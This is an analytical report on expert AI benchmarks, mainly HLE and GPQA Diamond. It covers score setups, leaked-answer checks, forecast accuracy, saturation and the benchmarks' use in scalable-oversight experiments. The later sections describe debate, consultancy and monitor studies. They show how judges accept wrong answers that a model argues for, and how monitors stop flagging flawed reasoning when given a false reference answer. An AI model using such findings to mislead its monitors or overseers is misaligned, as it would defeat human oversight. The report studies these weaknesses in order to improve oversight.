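Artificial Analysis's best published score on HLE's text-only questions was 55.5% in August, so saturation can't explain the set's removal from the index. The company replaced HLE with a refined and updated version, so it kept testing closed-ended expert questions. GPQA Diamond had no such replacement in the index.

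MMLU-Pro lost its place before scores reached their ceiling. The benchmark-tracking site Codesota lists its top models at about 91%, up from 72.6% at launch in June 2024. Codesota is a weak source because its best GPQA Diamond score, about 85%, is a year out of date, so the real MMLU-Pro record may be higher. With 12,032 questions, MMLU-Pro has a standard error of about 0.3 points at 91%, so it can still detect gaps of about one point between models. SuperGPQA doesn't appear in Artificial Analysis' catalogue, even as a legacy test.

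### HLE scores under different test setups

When models passed 50% on HLE depends on how evaluators ran the test. Some evaluators use all 2,500 questions and others only the 2,158 that need no image, and only some allow tools such as web search. The table lists results for each setup separately.

| When | Full set, no tools | Text only, no tools | Full set, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 2025 | 8.0% (o1) | 18.6% | 26.6% (OpenAI Deep Research) |
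| July 2025 | – | – | 44.4% (Grok 4 Heavy) |
| December 2025 | – | – | 53.0% (Zoom Federated AI) |
| February 2026 | 48.4% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) | 40.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 55.0% (Poetiq) |
| April 2026 | – | – | 64.7% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| August 2026 | – | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5) | – |
| November 2026 | 54.8% | – | – |

The tool-assisted scores come from Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which collects developers' own figures and includes an entry from Zoom. The 18.6% was the top score on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) two days before the organisers settled the final set. The 48.4% comes from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The 55.5%, a pass@1 score, comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, and the November figure comes from Scale AI's current leaderboard.

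The date when models passed half on HLE varies by most of a year depending on the test setup. Grok 4 Heavy was first, scoring 50.7% in July 2025 with tools on the text-only questions. On the full set with tools, GPT-5.2 Pro scored exactly 50.0% on December 11, 2025, and Zoom's system exceeded that later in the month. Without tools, the best full-set score was still 48.4% in February 2026, so models probably passed half that spring or summer.

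Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7% on the text questions and 44.4% on the full set, which implies that it got only about 5% of the image questions right. It answered about 1,094 of the 2,158 text questions correctly and about 1,110 of all 2,500, which leaves about 16 correct answers on the 342 image questions. The same subtraction for Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, gives about 45%. Some of the rise in full-set scores therefore came from models learning to read diagrams, which is weak evidence of greater specialist knowledge.

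Zoom lists Gemini 3 Deep Think at 53.4% on HLE with tools, five points above the score that Live Science reported. On HLE's text-only questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 24.9% in tests by Zhai and colleagues and 40.8% with tools in its developer's tests. The testers and settings differ, so tools may not account for the whole 16-point gap.

Artificial Analysis updated several of its tests, including HLE, on August 6, 2026, and reported slightly higher scores because its grading had become more robust. A small part of any rise in its scores across that date comes from the change in grading.

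HLE still separates the best models. On Scale AI's leaderboard of late November 2026, which doesn't allow tools, the leader scored 54.8%, 8.3 points above second place. Each score has a margin of error of about two points. The next five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 46.1%, scored between 44.3% and 46.5%, too close together to rank.

HLE and GPQA Diamond also rank some models differently. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88.9% on Diamond in Vals AI's tests, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.5%. With tools on the full HLE, Sonnet 5 scored 57.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.4%. Differences in how well the models search may explain part of the reversal.

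Two scores on Scale AI's leaderboard don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers on a 2,500-question test. One, 24.37%, matches 526 correct answers out of 2,158, so it is almost certainly a text-only result in a table of full-set results. The second-placed score, 46.50%, would need 1,162.5 correct answers, and its margin of error fits a run on about 2,390 questions. If the model failed to answer the other 110 and Scale AI left them out, counting them as wrong would lower the score to about 44.5%.

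The same leaderboard gives each model's calibration error. At launch, the errors were above 80 points for models that got less than 10% right. The current leader's error is 39 points, but a model that gave 94% confidence for every answer and got 55% right would have the same error, so the drop doesn't show that the leader is better at judging its own answers. The second-placed model's error is 20 points, so its average confidence was at most about 67%, which is 20 points above its accuracy and much lower than the early models' confidence.

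Live Science also reports that human experts score around 90% on HLE in their own fields. That is hard to reconcile with the audits of HLE's answer keys, which imply a ceiling of 71% to 85%. The 90% may be an estimate of how well experts should do, since the organisers' table of launch scores has no human result.

The best score without tools is 16 to 30 points below that ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview's 64.7% with tools is 6 to 20 points below it, so HLE could saturate first for models that can search.

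### HLE-Diamond

Half of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions are classed as reasoning and half as knowledge, and 27% include an image, compared with 14% in the original set. According to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Claude Opus 5.5 led at the launch of version 5.0 with 68%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just introduced, scored 37%. The 31-point gap is about 20 times the standard error of either score, so the set easily distinguishes these two models.

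The 68% is 12.5 points above the best text-only score on the original HLE, but the two scores aren't comparable. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than Claude Fable 5, which holds the record on the original. Correcting answer keys also raises scores, and a gain like the 7 to 10 points from Zhai and colleagues' repairs would account for most of the difference.

### Could leaked answers explain the scores?

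The questions and answer keys of GPQA, HLE and HLE-Diamond are public. The answers may therefore be in a model's training data, which is the usual form of contamination, or a model with web search may find them online during the test. Tests without tools, including Vals AI's GPQA runs, rule out such searches.

*GPQA.* The average score of *VeRA*'s 16 models hardly changed on rewritten Diamond questions, but a few of the models could still have memorised answers. If two had each gained four points that way, the average would have fallen by only half a point. The test also provides little evidence about the models that later scored above 95%.

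The effect of thinking time is some further evidence against memorisation. OpenAI's o3 scored five points higher on Diamond at high effort than at low effort, and a model that had memorised the answer letters would not need long reasoning to produce them. A model that had memorised the whole answer key, including its errors, would also score near 100%, but the best of the 138 models in Vals AI's table scored 95.5%. This evidence doesn't rule out that a model saw some of the questions. A few extra points from having seen them would be enough to change the order at the top, where one answer separates first and second place.

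*HLE without tools.* Scale AI doesn't report results on HLE's private questions. In the September 17, 2026 version of HLE-Rolling, the organisers moved some of them into the public set to replace easy questions. The moved questions can no longer reveal contamination in models trained after that date, but they could still do so for earlier models if evaluators published separate scores on them.

The repairs to HLE's answer keys allow a rough check. Suppose a model has memorised a share r of the published answers and can solve a share k of the remaining questions by itself. Its score on the original keys is then

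s = r + (1 − r)k

A model that had memorised the published answers would still give them on the questions that Zhai and colleagues changed, so its score on the old version of those questions should be at least r, the share of answers it had memorised. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19.0% on the old version, so r is at most about 19%. Its total score was 40.4%, so k, the share of HLE it could solve without memorised answers, is at least (0.404 − 0.19)/(1 − 0.19), or 26%, three times o1's score at launch.

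The real value of r is probably much lower than 19%. The auditors changed only the wording of some questions, so a model could match the old key on those by solving the problem. The calculation also assumes that leaked answers are as likely to cover the changed questions as the others. It applies only to models from before the repairs, because Zhai and colleagues published their corrected version and later models may have seen both sets of answers.

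*HLE with tools.* Zoom warns that an agent searching without a filter may find the answer to its question, because search engines have indexed copies of HLE, as well as papers and blog posts about it. Blocking the website that hosts the dataset isn't enough, according to Zoom. It marks the entries whose developers mention some kind of filtering, which are 29 of the 39 full-set entries, including the top eight. The mark shows only that a developer mentioned a filter, and some developers may have filtered without saying so.

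Search leakage could have added at most the total gain from tools. That gain was about five points for Gemini 3 Deep Think, including any benefit from running calculations and reading legitimate sources. It was 16 points for DeepSeek V3.2, which has no filtering mark, so leaked answers could account for more of its score. A direct test would be to run the same agent with and without a strict filter and check which answers it lost with the filter.

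Legitimate searching has probably become more effective too. HLE's organisers screened for searchable questions with GPT-4o's search models and Perplexity's Sonar, and a 2026 agent can read more pages than those models could and combine what it finds.

*The move to private questions.* Artificial Analysis raised the weight of private questions and answers in its index from 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5.0, to make it harder for developers to tune models to the test. IT之家 reports that the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12 with version 5.0, and attributes this to models losing points they had gained by optimising for public questions. The evidence for that is thin, because version 5.0 also gave much more weight to long practical tasks, which could have widened the gap by itself. The tests that IT之家 names as having the most striking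 gaps, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, are also both public. A better check would be to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on the original HLE without tools. A much higher score there than on HLE-Diamond's new questions would suggest that it had learned the old ones.

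## Forecasts of when these sets would be solved, and how they fared

Phan and colleagues wrote when they introduced HLE that models could plausibly exceed 50% on it by the end of 2025. The best score on the full set was then 8%, but models had quickly gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks. The forecast is hard to score because they gave no probability and didn't specify whether scores achieved with tools count.

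With web search and other tools, models only just passed 50% by the end of 2025. The best score that December was 53.0%, which Zoom reported for its own system. Without tools, the best score was still 48.4% in mid-February 2026, according to Live Science. "Humanity's Last Exam" had tested models without tools, so that is the fairer comparison, and by that standard its forecast was a few months too optimistic.

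### HLE at the end of 2025

On March 18, 2025, Metaculus, a site that combines volunteers' forecasts into a median, opened *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), a question about the best score on the full HLE before 2026. Metaculus also displayed the current median beside related questions, such as romeodean's *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025* (2024), about a test of AI assistants. The medians below are undated, but the number of forecasters gives their rough order.

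| Forecasters | Median | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 64.6% | 50.6% to 75.1% |
| 24 | 55.4% | – |
| 24 | 49.3% | 43.5% to 57.4% |
| 47 | 61% | 51.8% to 72.5% |
| 54 | 51.9% | 40.1% to 62.5% |

These medians range from four points too low to twelve points too high compared with Zoom's 53.0%, and the last is off by one point. All five are higher than the best score without tools. The question's title doesn't mention tools, so it doesn't show which comparison is right.

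Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, faced the same ambiguity. The market *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025* (2025) was to resolve on Scale AI's leaderboard, which doesn't allow tools, "or other credible sources", which might. Traders put the chance of a score above 50% at 55% at one point and at 11% at another, probably late in the year.

Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* divided the possible scores into ten-point bands, with Scale AI's leaderboard as the preferred source. When traders had bet about 53,000 units of play money, the bands above 50% had a combined probability of 37%. By 76,000 units, it was 57%. The extra betting seems to have made the forecast worse. The high score on the Center for AI Safety's own dashboard was 38.3% on February 2, 2026, and if Scale AI's figure was similar, the right band was 30 to 40%. Traders had earlier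 made that band their favorite, at 22%, but it later fell to 13%.

The 38.3% comes from Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), which specifies its source better by naming the dashboard, the column and the hour at which the organisers will read the score. But the column belongs to a "Text Capabilities Index", while the question describes a set that includes images.

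### GPQA Diamond

The forecast that looks most accurate comes from a Metaculus question from March 2024, romeodean's *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025* (2024). The closing median was 87.6% and the result was 87.7%. However, forecasting stayed open until December 31, and the result was probably OpenAI's early figure for o3, which it previewed that December, so anyone who had read the announcement knew the answer. The question about AI assistants closed the same way, with a median of 65% and a result of 65.12%.

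Medians from before the o3 preview are a better test. Metaculus' *In the following years, what will be the highest LLM scores* covers GPQA Diamond year by year. The first set of medians in the table probably dates from autumn 2024, because the accompanying lower quartile for 2024, 78.5%, is close to the 78% that OpenAI reported for o1 that September. The later medians appeared beside romeodean's questions after the 2024 result was known.

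| Year | Early median | Middle half | Later medians | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 80.5% | 78.5% to 83.3% | – | 87.7% |
| 2025 | 87.5% | 83.8% to 91.9% | 92.8% to 93.5% | About 92% |
| 2026 | 93.9% | 89.4% to 97.4% | 97.2% to 98.2% | 96.5% by November |
| 2027 | 97.8% | 94.2% to 99.4% | – | – |

The early forecasts were seven points too low for a date only a few months away, and the result fell well outside their middle range. They were also too low for 2025 and 2026, but by less. After o3, forecasters raised their medians for both years by three to six points, which was slightly too much. The 92% for 2025 is the score OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2, and Vals AI measured almost the same score. A developer's figure for a slower, more expensive mode could have been higher.

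Traders on Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025) forecast the year well. When the best known score was 88.4%, they gave 2026 a 67% chance and split nearly all the rest among the following three years. Vals AI measured Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, at 95.45%.

### Older and harder tests

The record on other tests is mixed. In 2020, MMLU's designers expected it to last, but GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it less than three years later. Forecasts for QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts, were too high. The Metaculus question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022) had a median forecast of 80.6% for January 2025, and the result was 69.7%. The SAT-style score subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer, the usual correction for guessing. The result may be low partly because of a lack of published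 tests of the newest models.

The forecast for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems, was further off. The 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) gave a median of 65.7%. In October 2025, with eleven weeks left, the best single run Epoch AI had seen scored 29%.

Epoch AI had projected a score of 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) tested whether this was plausible by counting how many problems any model had ever solved. One run of GPT-5 solved 29%, and 32 runs together solved 46%. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 percentage points for the first to 1.5 for the fifth. All models' runs together solved 57%, and Epoch AI guessed that even unlimited runs would solve less than 70%.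 Lucky guesses would inflate this count on GPQA, which is multiple choice, but the method would suit the three quarters of HLE's questions that require an exact answer.

Epoch AI assumed that at most 10% of the problems were faulty and concluded that about 20% were beyond the models of the time. But its June 2026 update, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some that looked out of reach may only have had wrong answer keys. By September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the corrected set, so models had almost certainly passed 70% on the easier tiers by then.

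Epoch AI also reviewed a survey that asked people to predict 2025 scores on five tests related to AI research and development. It judged the median forecasts mostly accurate in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which suggests that benchmark scores can sometimes be predicted a year ahead.

### Extrapolating GPQA Diamond

A trend line is a useful baseline for these forecasts because anyone can compute it. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-4o scored 50.3% (May 2024) and o3 scored 84.1% (April 2025), a gain of about 3.1 points a month. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in September 2025 and 115% in February 2026.

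A logistic curve levels off instead. It assumes the odds that a model knows an answer grow by a constant factor each month. If c is the guess-corrected score, the odds are c/(1 − c).

- GPT-4o has c = 33.7%, so its odds are 0.51.
- o3 has c = 78.8%, so its odds are 3.72, which is 7.3 times as high after 11 months, or about 1.2 times per month.
- Ten more months at that rate multiply the odds by 6.1, to 22.6.
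- Odds of 22.6 mean c = 22.6/23.6 = 95.8%, and adding the lucky guesses back gives a score of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.958, or 96.8%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.5% in February 2026, 1.3 points below the curve's prediction. The curve does better because a model can only gain points on questions it still gets wrong, and few were left. Near 100%, though, a small error in points can mean a larger error in predicted progress. The curve predicted about six wrong answers out of 198, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score corresponds to nine. Its odds had grown by a factor of 4.2 since o3, to 15.5, instead of the predicted factor of 6.1.

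The test is also weaker than it looks, because the two starting points were chosen after the result was known. Someone forecasting in August 2025 could have picked different ones from the same table.

| Starting points | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 114.8% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o and Grok 4 | 107.0% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 99.7% | 93.1% |
| o1 and GPT-5 | 94.9% | 91.6% |

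With the last pair, the straight line is within a point of the actual score and the curve is four points off. GPT-4o and Grok 4 are the most defensible pair, since each led Vals AI's table when it came out, and they give the best curve. But that rule is easier to state in hindsight. Noise in the scores also matters, since moving o3's score up or down by one standard error changes the first forecast to 97.9% or 95.5%.

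Other details of the curve are just as easy to adjust. Leaving out the correction for guessing gives 96.0%, which is closer to the actual score than the corrected forecast. Assuming that errors in the answer key limit scores to 98% gives 95.5%, exactly right, but nobody had measured that limit in April 2025. The result supports the general idea that scores level off, but it doesn't show that this particular curve is correct.

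### Can saturation be predicted from a test's design?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, looked for features that go with saturation. Its 23 annotators recorded the properties of 60 text-only benchmarks, including their age, size, format and authorship. The team then measured how tightly the five best models were bunched on each one. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of questions, the measure is

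R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index R compares the gap between first and fifth place with the noise, and is close to 1 when the gap is tiny. The team replaced the n in the ordinary standard error with √n so that a few very large tests wouldn't dominate the results. It called an index of at least 0.7 high and at least 0.9 very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

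Older benchmarks tended to be slightly more saturated. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five, but the trend wasn't statistically significant by itself. In a regression on all the properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Neither keeping the questions private nor using open-ended answers made a measurable difference, although only eight of the benchmarks were private. Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age, though the team warns that age still confounds that comparison.

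The link between the index and the number of questions is partly built into the formula. Vals AI's five best scores on GPQA Diamond range from 93.94% to 95.45%, which gives an index of 0.97. The same five scores on a set of 10,000 questions would give an index of 0.80, because the estimated noise in the scores would be smaller. More questions do help to separate models, but the regression is not independent evidence of that.

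Using √n also raises the index for large sets. HLE's 2,500 questions count as 50, so the scores on Scale AI's leaderboard of November 2026 give an index between 0.33 and 0.47, which the team would call moderate saturation. With the ordinary standard error, the index would be almost zero, since the leader is well ahead of the rest. The team tested this choice and found that it barely changed the ranking of benchmarks (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category.

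The study's main limitation for a forecaster is that it took one snapshot of each benchmark. The regression explains 88% of the variation in the index, but that figure comes from the same 60 benchmarks that the team used to fit it. The regression could suggest that a small set like Diamond would lose its power to separate models sooner than a large one, but it can't predict when a new test will saturate.

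### What the misses have in common

Forecasts for GPQA in 2024 were too low, while those for FrontierMath, QuALITY and HLE (without tools) were too high. Forecasters in 2024 may not have allowed for a jump like o3's, and those in 2025 may then have expected a similar jump on the next hard test. This is a guess, because there were so few forecasting questions, often with only 15 to 50 forecasters on each.

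Tools and other aids matter more than the direction of a forecast's error. On HLE, the same forecast could be right or wrong depending on whether they were allowed. On GPQA, the equivalent aid was repeated sampling. Manifold (2024) ran a market on the best Diamond score of 2024 that counted "any post-training enhancements". Its starting figure was 59.5% for Claude 3 Opus, from a majority vote over 32 answers. Anthropic's ordinary figure for that model was 50.4%, so a forecaster who read only the headline score started nine points too low.

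Some forecasting questions had no clear answer, whatever the models scored. Manifold's *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025* used the 74% from GPQA's extended set as its human standard. A commenter could find no outside test of any model on that set and thought the market probably couldn't be resolved. On Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 70% accuracy*, traders disagreed over the word "major". One pointed out that o1 had scored 78.3%, and another replied that o1 wasn't a major release by the market's definition.

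Wrong answer keys can put a threshold out of reach. Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score* (2025) concerns HLE, where audits put the share of faulty answers at about 15% to 29%. To score 95%, a model with perfect knowledge would have to match two thirds of the faulty keys if 15% of answers are faulty, and five in six if 29% are. Most of those keys are exact answers that it would rarely match by luck. The 85% threshold in Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* (2025) is just about attainable at the lower error rate, but at the higher one a perfect model would need to match about half of the faulty keys. Unless the organisers correct the keys first, a score of 95% on the original HLE would be better evidence of leaked answers than of expert knowledge.

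## Expert question sets as test material for supervising stronger models

David Rein's team built GPQA for research on scalable oversight, the study of how people, or weaker models standing in for them, can judge answers from a system with more expertise than they have. Developers train models partly on such judgments, so approving answers that only look right trains the model to produce more of them. Oversight experiments need a model that makes mistakes, and as scores on GPQA Diamond rose, researchers had fewer mistakes to study.

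### What an oversight experiment needs

Researchers need questions with trusted answers to tell whether the judge decided correctly. The judge must be unable to find the answer alone, or help from a model would make no difference. The model must sometimes be wrong, or a judge who always agreed with it would look like a good supervisor.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) calls its version of this design sandwiching. Non-experts try to get reliable work from a model that is better at the task than they are, and experts, who are better than the model, check the result. In practice, an answer key usually replaces the experts.

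GPQA suited this design when it came out because GPT-4 scored 39%, between non-experts at 34% and experts at 65%. GPT-4o, which scored about 50% in mid-2024, was a better fit because GPT-4 was only five points ahead of non-experts and could give them little help.

The 2022 experiments used two older tests, including MMLU, and people who talked to a model outscored both the model and people working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU, people were less likely to be right when they had more than one exchange with the model. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. GPQA's questions mostly rule it out, because non-experts rarely know the answers.

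### Three experimental designs

Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment with 192 people, using two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions alone, discussed each with a chatbot and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of the four correctly.

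People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking with the model, below the 75% they would have got by always accepting its direct answer. They were right in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the direct answer was wrong. Their total score implies that they were wrong in about 18% of the cases where the direct answer was right. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had given the right answer during the conversation.

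Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This made them more accurate when the model's direct answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

In **consultancy**, one model, the consultant, argues for an answer, and the judge questions it and then decides. In the standard version, researchers assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), consultancy has the same structure as everyday use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

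In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and a judge reads the transcript and picks a winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so the honest debater has an advantage even when the judge couldn't have found the flaw alone.

### Debate and consultancy on GPQA

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate and consultancy on GPQA and other question sets, with models as judges. They reduced each GPQA question to two options, the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, and sampled 128 questions per set. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as the debaters and consultants, while the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

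Debate gave more accurate judgments than standard consultancy, but that is a weak comparison because the consultant is wrong half the time. A harder test compares debate with a judge who answers without help. That test combined GPQA with four other sets in which the judge sees everything the debaters see, so its results are for the whole group, not GPQA alone.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
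|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Those rows show little or no benefit from debate.

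In a second version of GPQA, the debaters also saw the question writer's explanation and could quote from it, while the judge saw only the quotes. On this version and two reading tests with the same arrangement, debate helped every judge except Gemma. Giving the judge the full text worked better than debate, so much of debate's benefit on these tests may come from passing information to the judge.

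The open versions of the two designs, in which the first model chooses which answer to argue for, are closer to real supervision. In open consultancy, the consultant chose the right answer on 84% of the questions in the five-set group, and judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, judges did much better than in open consultancy when the first model had chosen wrongly and somewhat worse when it had chosen correctly. This is the study's best evidence for debate, and it depends entirely on the 16% of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got wrong, or about 100 of 640.

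### What saturation removes

The important number for an oversight experiment is the share of the model's errors that the judge catches, and its precision depends on how many errors the model makes. The table shows the standard error when the measured catch rate is 50%.

| Model | Score on Diamond | Wrong answers out of 198 | Standard error of the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, at GPQA's release | 39% | 121 | 4.5 points |
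| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 98 | 5.1 points |
| o1 | 73.2% | 53 | 6.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 29 | 9.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | 16 | 12.5 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 7 | 18.9 points |

If a method caught 69 of GPT-4's 121 errors, the Wilson interval for its true catch rate would be 48% to 66%. If it caught four of GPT-6 Astra's seven, the interval would be 25% to 84%, which includes both poor and very good methods. To show that one method beats another on those seven errors, the better one would have to catch at least six that the other missed, and miss none that the other caught. If two methods were equally good, a five-to-nothing split would still come up by chance one time in 16.

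Some of the seven apparent errors may come from faulty answer keys rather than from the model. If all of them did, a perfect checker would approve every answer and be scored as having caught no errors.

Converting the questions to two options makes the shortage of wrong answers worse. If GPT-4 knew 18.7% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would get about 52 of 128 two-option questions wrong. GPT-6 Astra would get about three wrong.

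Saturation also makes accepting every answer the best strategy. Suppose that judges catch 37.5% of a model's errors and reject 18% of its right answers, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. With GPT-4 on Diamond, they would gain about 45 questions and lose 14. With GPT-6 Astra, they would gain three and lose 34. Above a model accuracy of about 68%, judges with these rates would score higher if they checked nothing. Real judges would probably adjust to a more reliable model, but no oversight method could add more than 3.7 points to GPT-6 Astra's score.

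Running a strong model many times produces more wrong answers, but they tend to be on the same questions, so they add little information.

### Supervising weaker models

Researchers can still use Diamond if they supervise a weaker model. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, for instance, tests automatic error detectors on answers from five models, including Llama 3 70B. Epoch AI scored that model at 38%, which means it got about 123 questions wrong.

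This keeps Diamond's carefully checked answer keys and the kind of errors that models make unprompted. However, a human judge with web access can now ask a far stronger model for the answer, so experimenters would have to restrict the web access that is part of GPQA's design. A model judge would have to be weaker than an already weak system, and Gemma 7B's results show that a judge can be too weak to benefit from any help.

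It's also unclear whether the results would carry over to stronger systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested oversight in four games and found that every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. So a method that catches half of Llama's mistakes may catch far fewer of GPT-6 Astra's.

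### Assigning a model the wrong answer

In standard consultancy and debate, researchers can tell the model to defend a wrong option on all 198 Diamond questions, whatever its score, so saturation doesn't reduce the number of arguments for wrong answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) does this with 100 school maths problems by generating plausible wrong answers to them.

Judges probably catch a model's mistake more easily when researchers assigned it than when the model made it on its own. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, judges were less accurate when a consultant model had chosen the wrong answer itself than when it had been assigned one. They suggest that the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average, while assigned errors fall on easy and hard questions alike. Developers also train models to be honest, which may make them poor at arguing for a wrong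 answer they were assigned.

Newer studies with human judges also assign sides, but on topics that people have opinions about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over them. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

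Debate raised the human judges' overall accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The debate percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people, and the consultancy percentages match 41 and 39 from 80. If those are the group sizes, the final gap between the groups is 8.9 points with a standard error of 7.6, so the evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Debate didn't consistently help model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%.

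A related approach plants errors in written solutions. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides correct and deliberately flawed solutions for 191 of the 198 Diamond questions, with experts checking them and marking the errors. Researchers can then see whether a judge rejected a solution because of its flaw or for an unrelated reason, which they can't learn from an answer key. It's uncertain how closely planted flaws resemble the mistakes strong models make.

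### Moving to Humanity's Last Exam

Models make many errors on HLE without being prompted to. The best model without tools scored 54.8% in November 2026, so it missed about 1,130 of the 2,500 questions. But if 15% to 29% of the answer keys are faulty and the model never matches them, 375 to 725 of those misses come from faulty keys. Between a third and nearly two thirds of the errors that a judge is supposed to catch would then be right or defensible answers.

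Repaired versions of the question sets help by giving supervisors more model errors to catch. Zhai and colleagues passed 668 questions unchanged in their audit, and a model that scored 55% on them would still make about 300 errors, more than twice as many as GPT-4 made on Diamond.

However, HLE has no measured gap between experts and non-experts. An experimenter would first have to show that the chosen judges can't answer the questions alone. For GPQA, the team tested this by paying three people per question to try answering it. Three quarters of HLE's questions also aren't multiple choice, so a debate needs someone to write a plausible wrong answer.

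### Judging the argument instead of the answer

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so experimenters could ask judges to find errors in the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues, the physicists who checked HLE's physics questions, tested this in September 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 HLE questions, for a total of 237 solutions. Physicists looked for the first false step in each solution, as did models in a separate debate, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

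| Final answer | Reasoning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 130 |
| Wrong | Contains an error | 83 |
| Right | Contains an error | 24 |

Eight models then acted as monitors, looking for errors in the solutions. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had written a third of the solutions. The study scores the monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed. Random guessing scores 50%. Without the reference answer, the monitors averaged 63.7%, ranging from 52.5% for the weakest to 84.4% for Claude Fable 5. When they received an answer labelled as correct, the average rose to 79.6%.

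Nearly all of that gain came from comparing final answers with the reference. Monitors flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong final answers when they had the reference answer. Among the 24 solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, the share they flagged fell by 8 points, though the uncertainty range includes no change. A rule that flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the reference would score 88.8% without using the reasoning.

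The researchers then kept the solutions the same and changed the reference answer. When they presented a wrong solution's own answer as the correct one, seven monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no reference answer. Fable 5's rate fell from 83% with no reference answer to 19% with the wrong one. When the researchers attached a false reference answer to sound solutions, the monitors flagged them 58 points more often, and 83% of the new flags were for a step in the middle of the reasoning. Any experiment that uses HLE's uncorrected answer keys would have the same problem by accident, since the researchers found 16 faulty answers among 99 questions.

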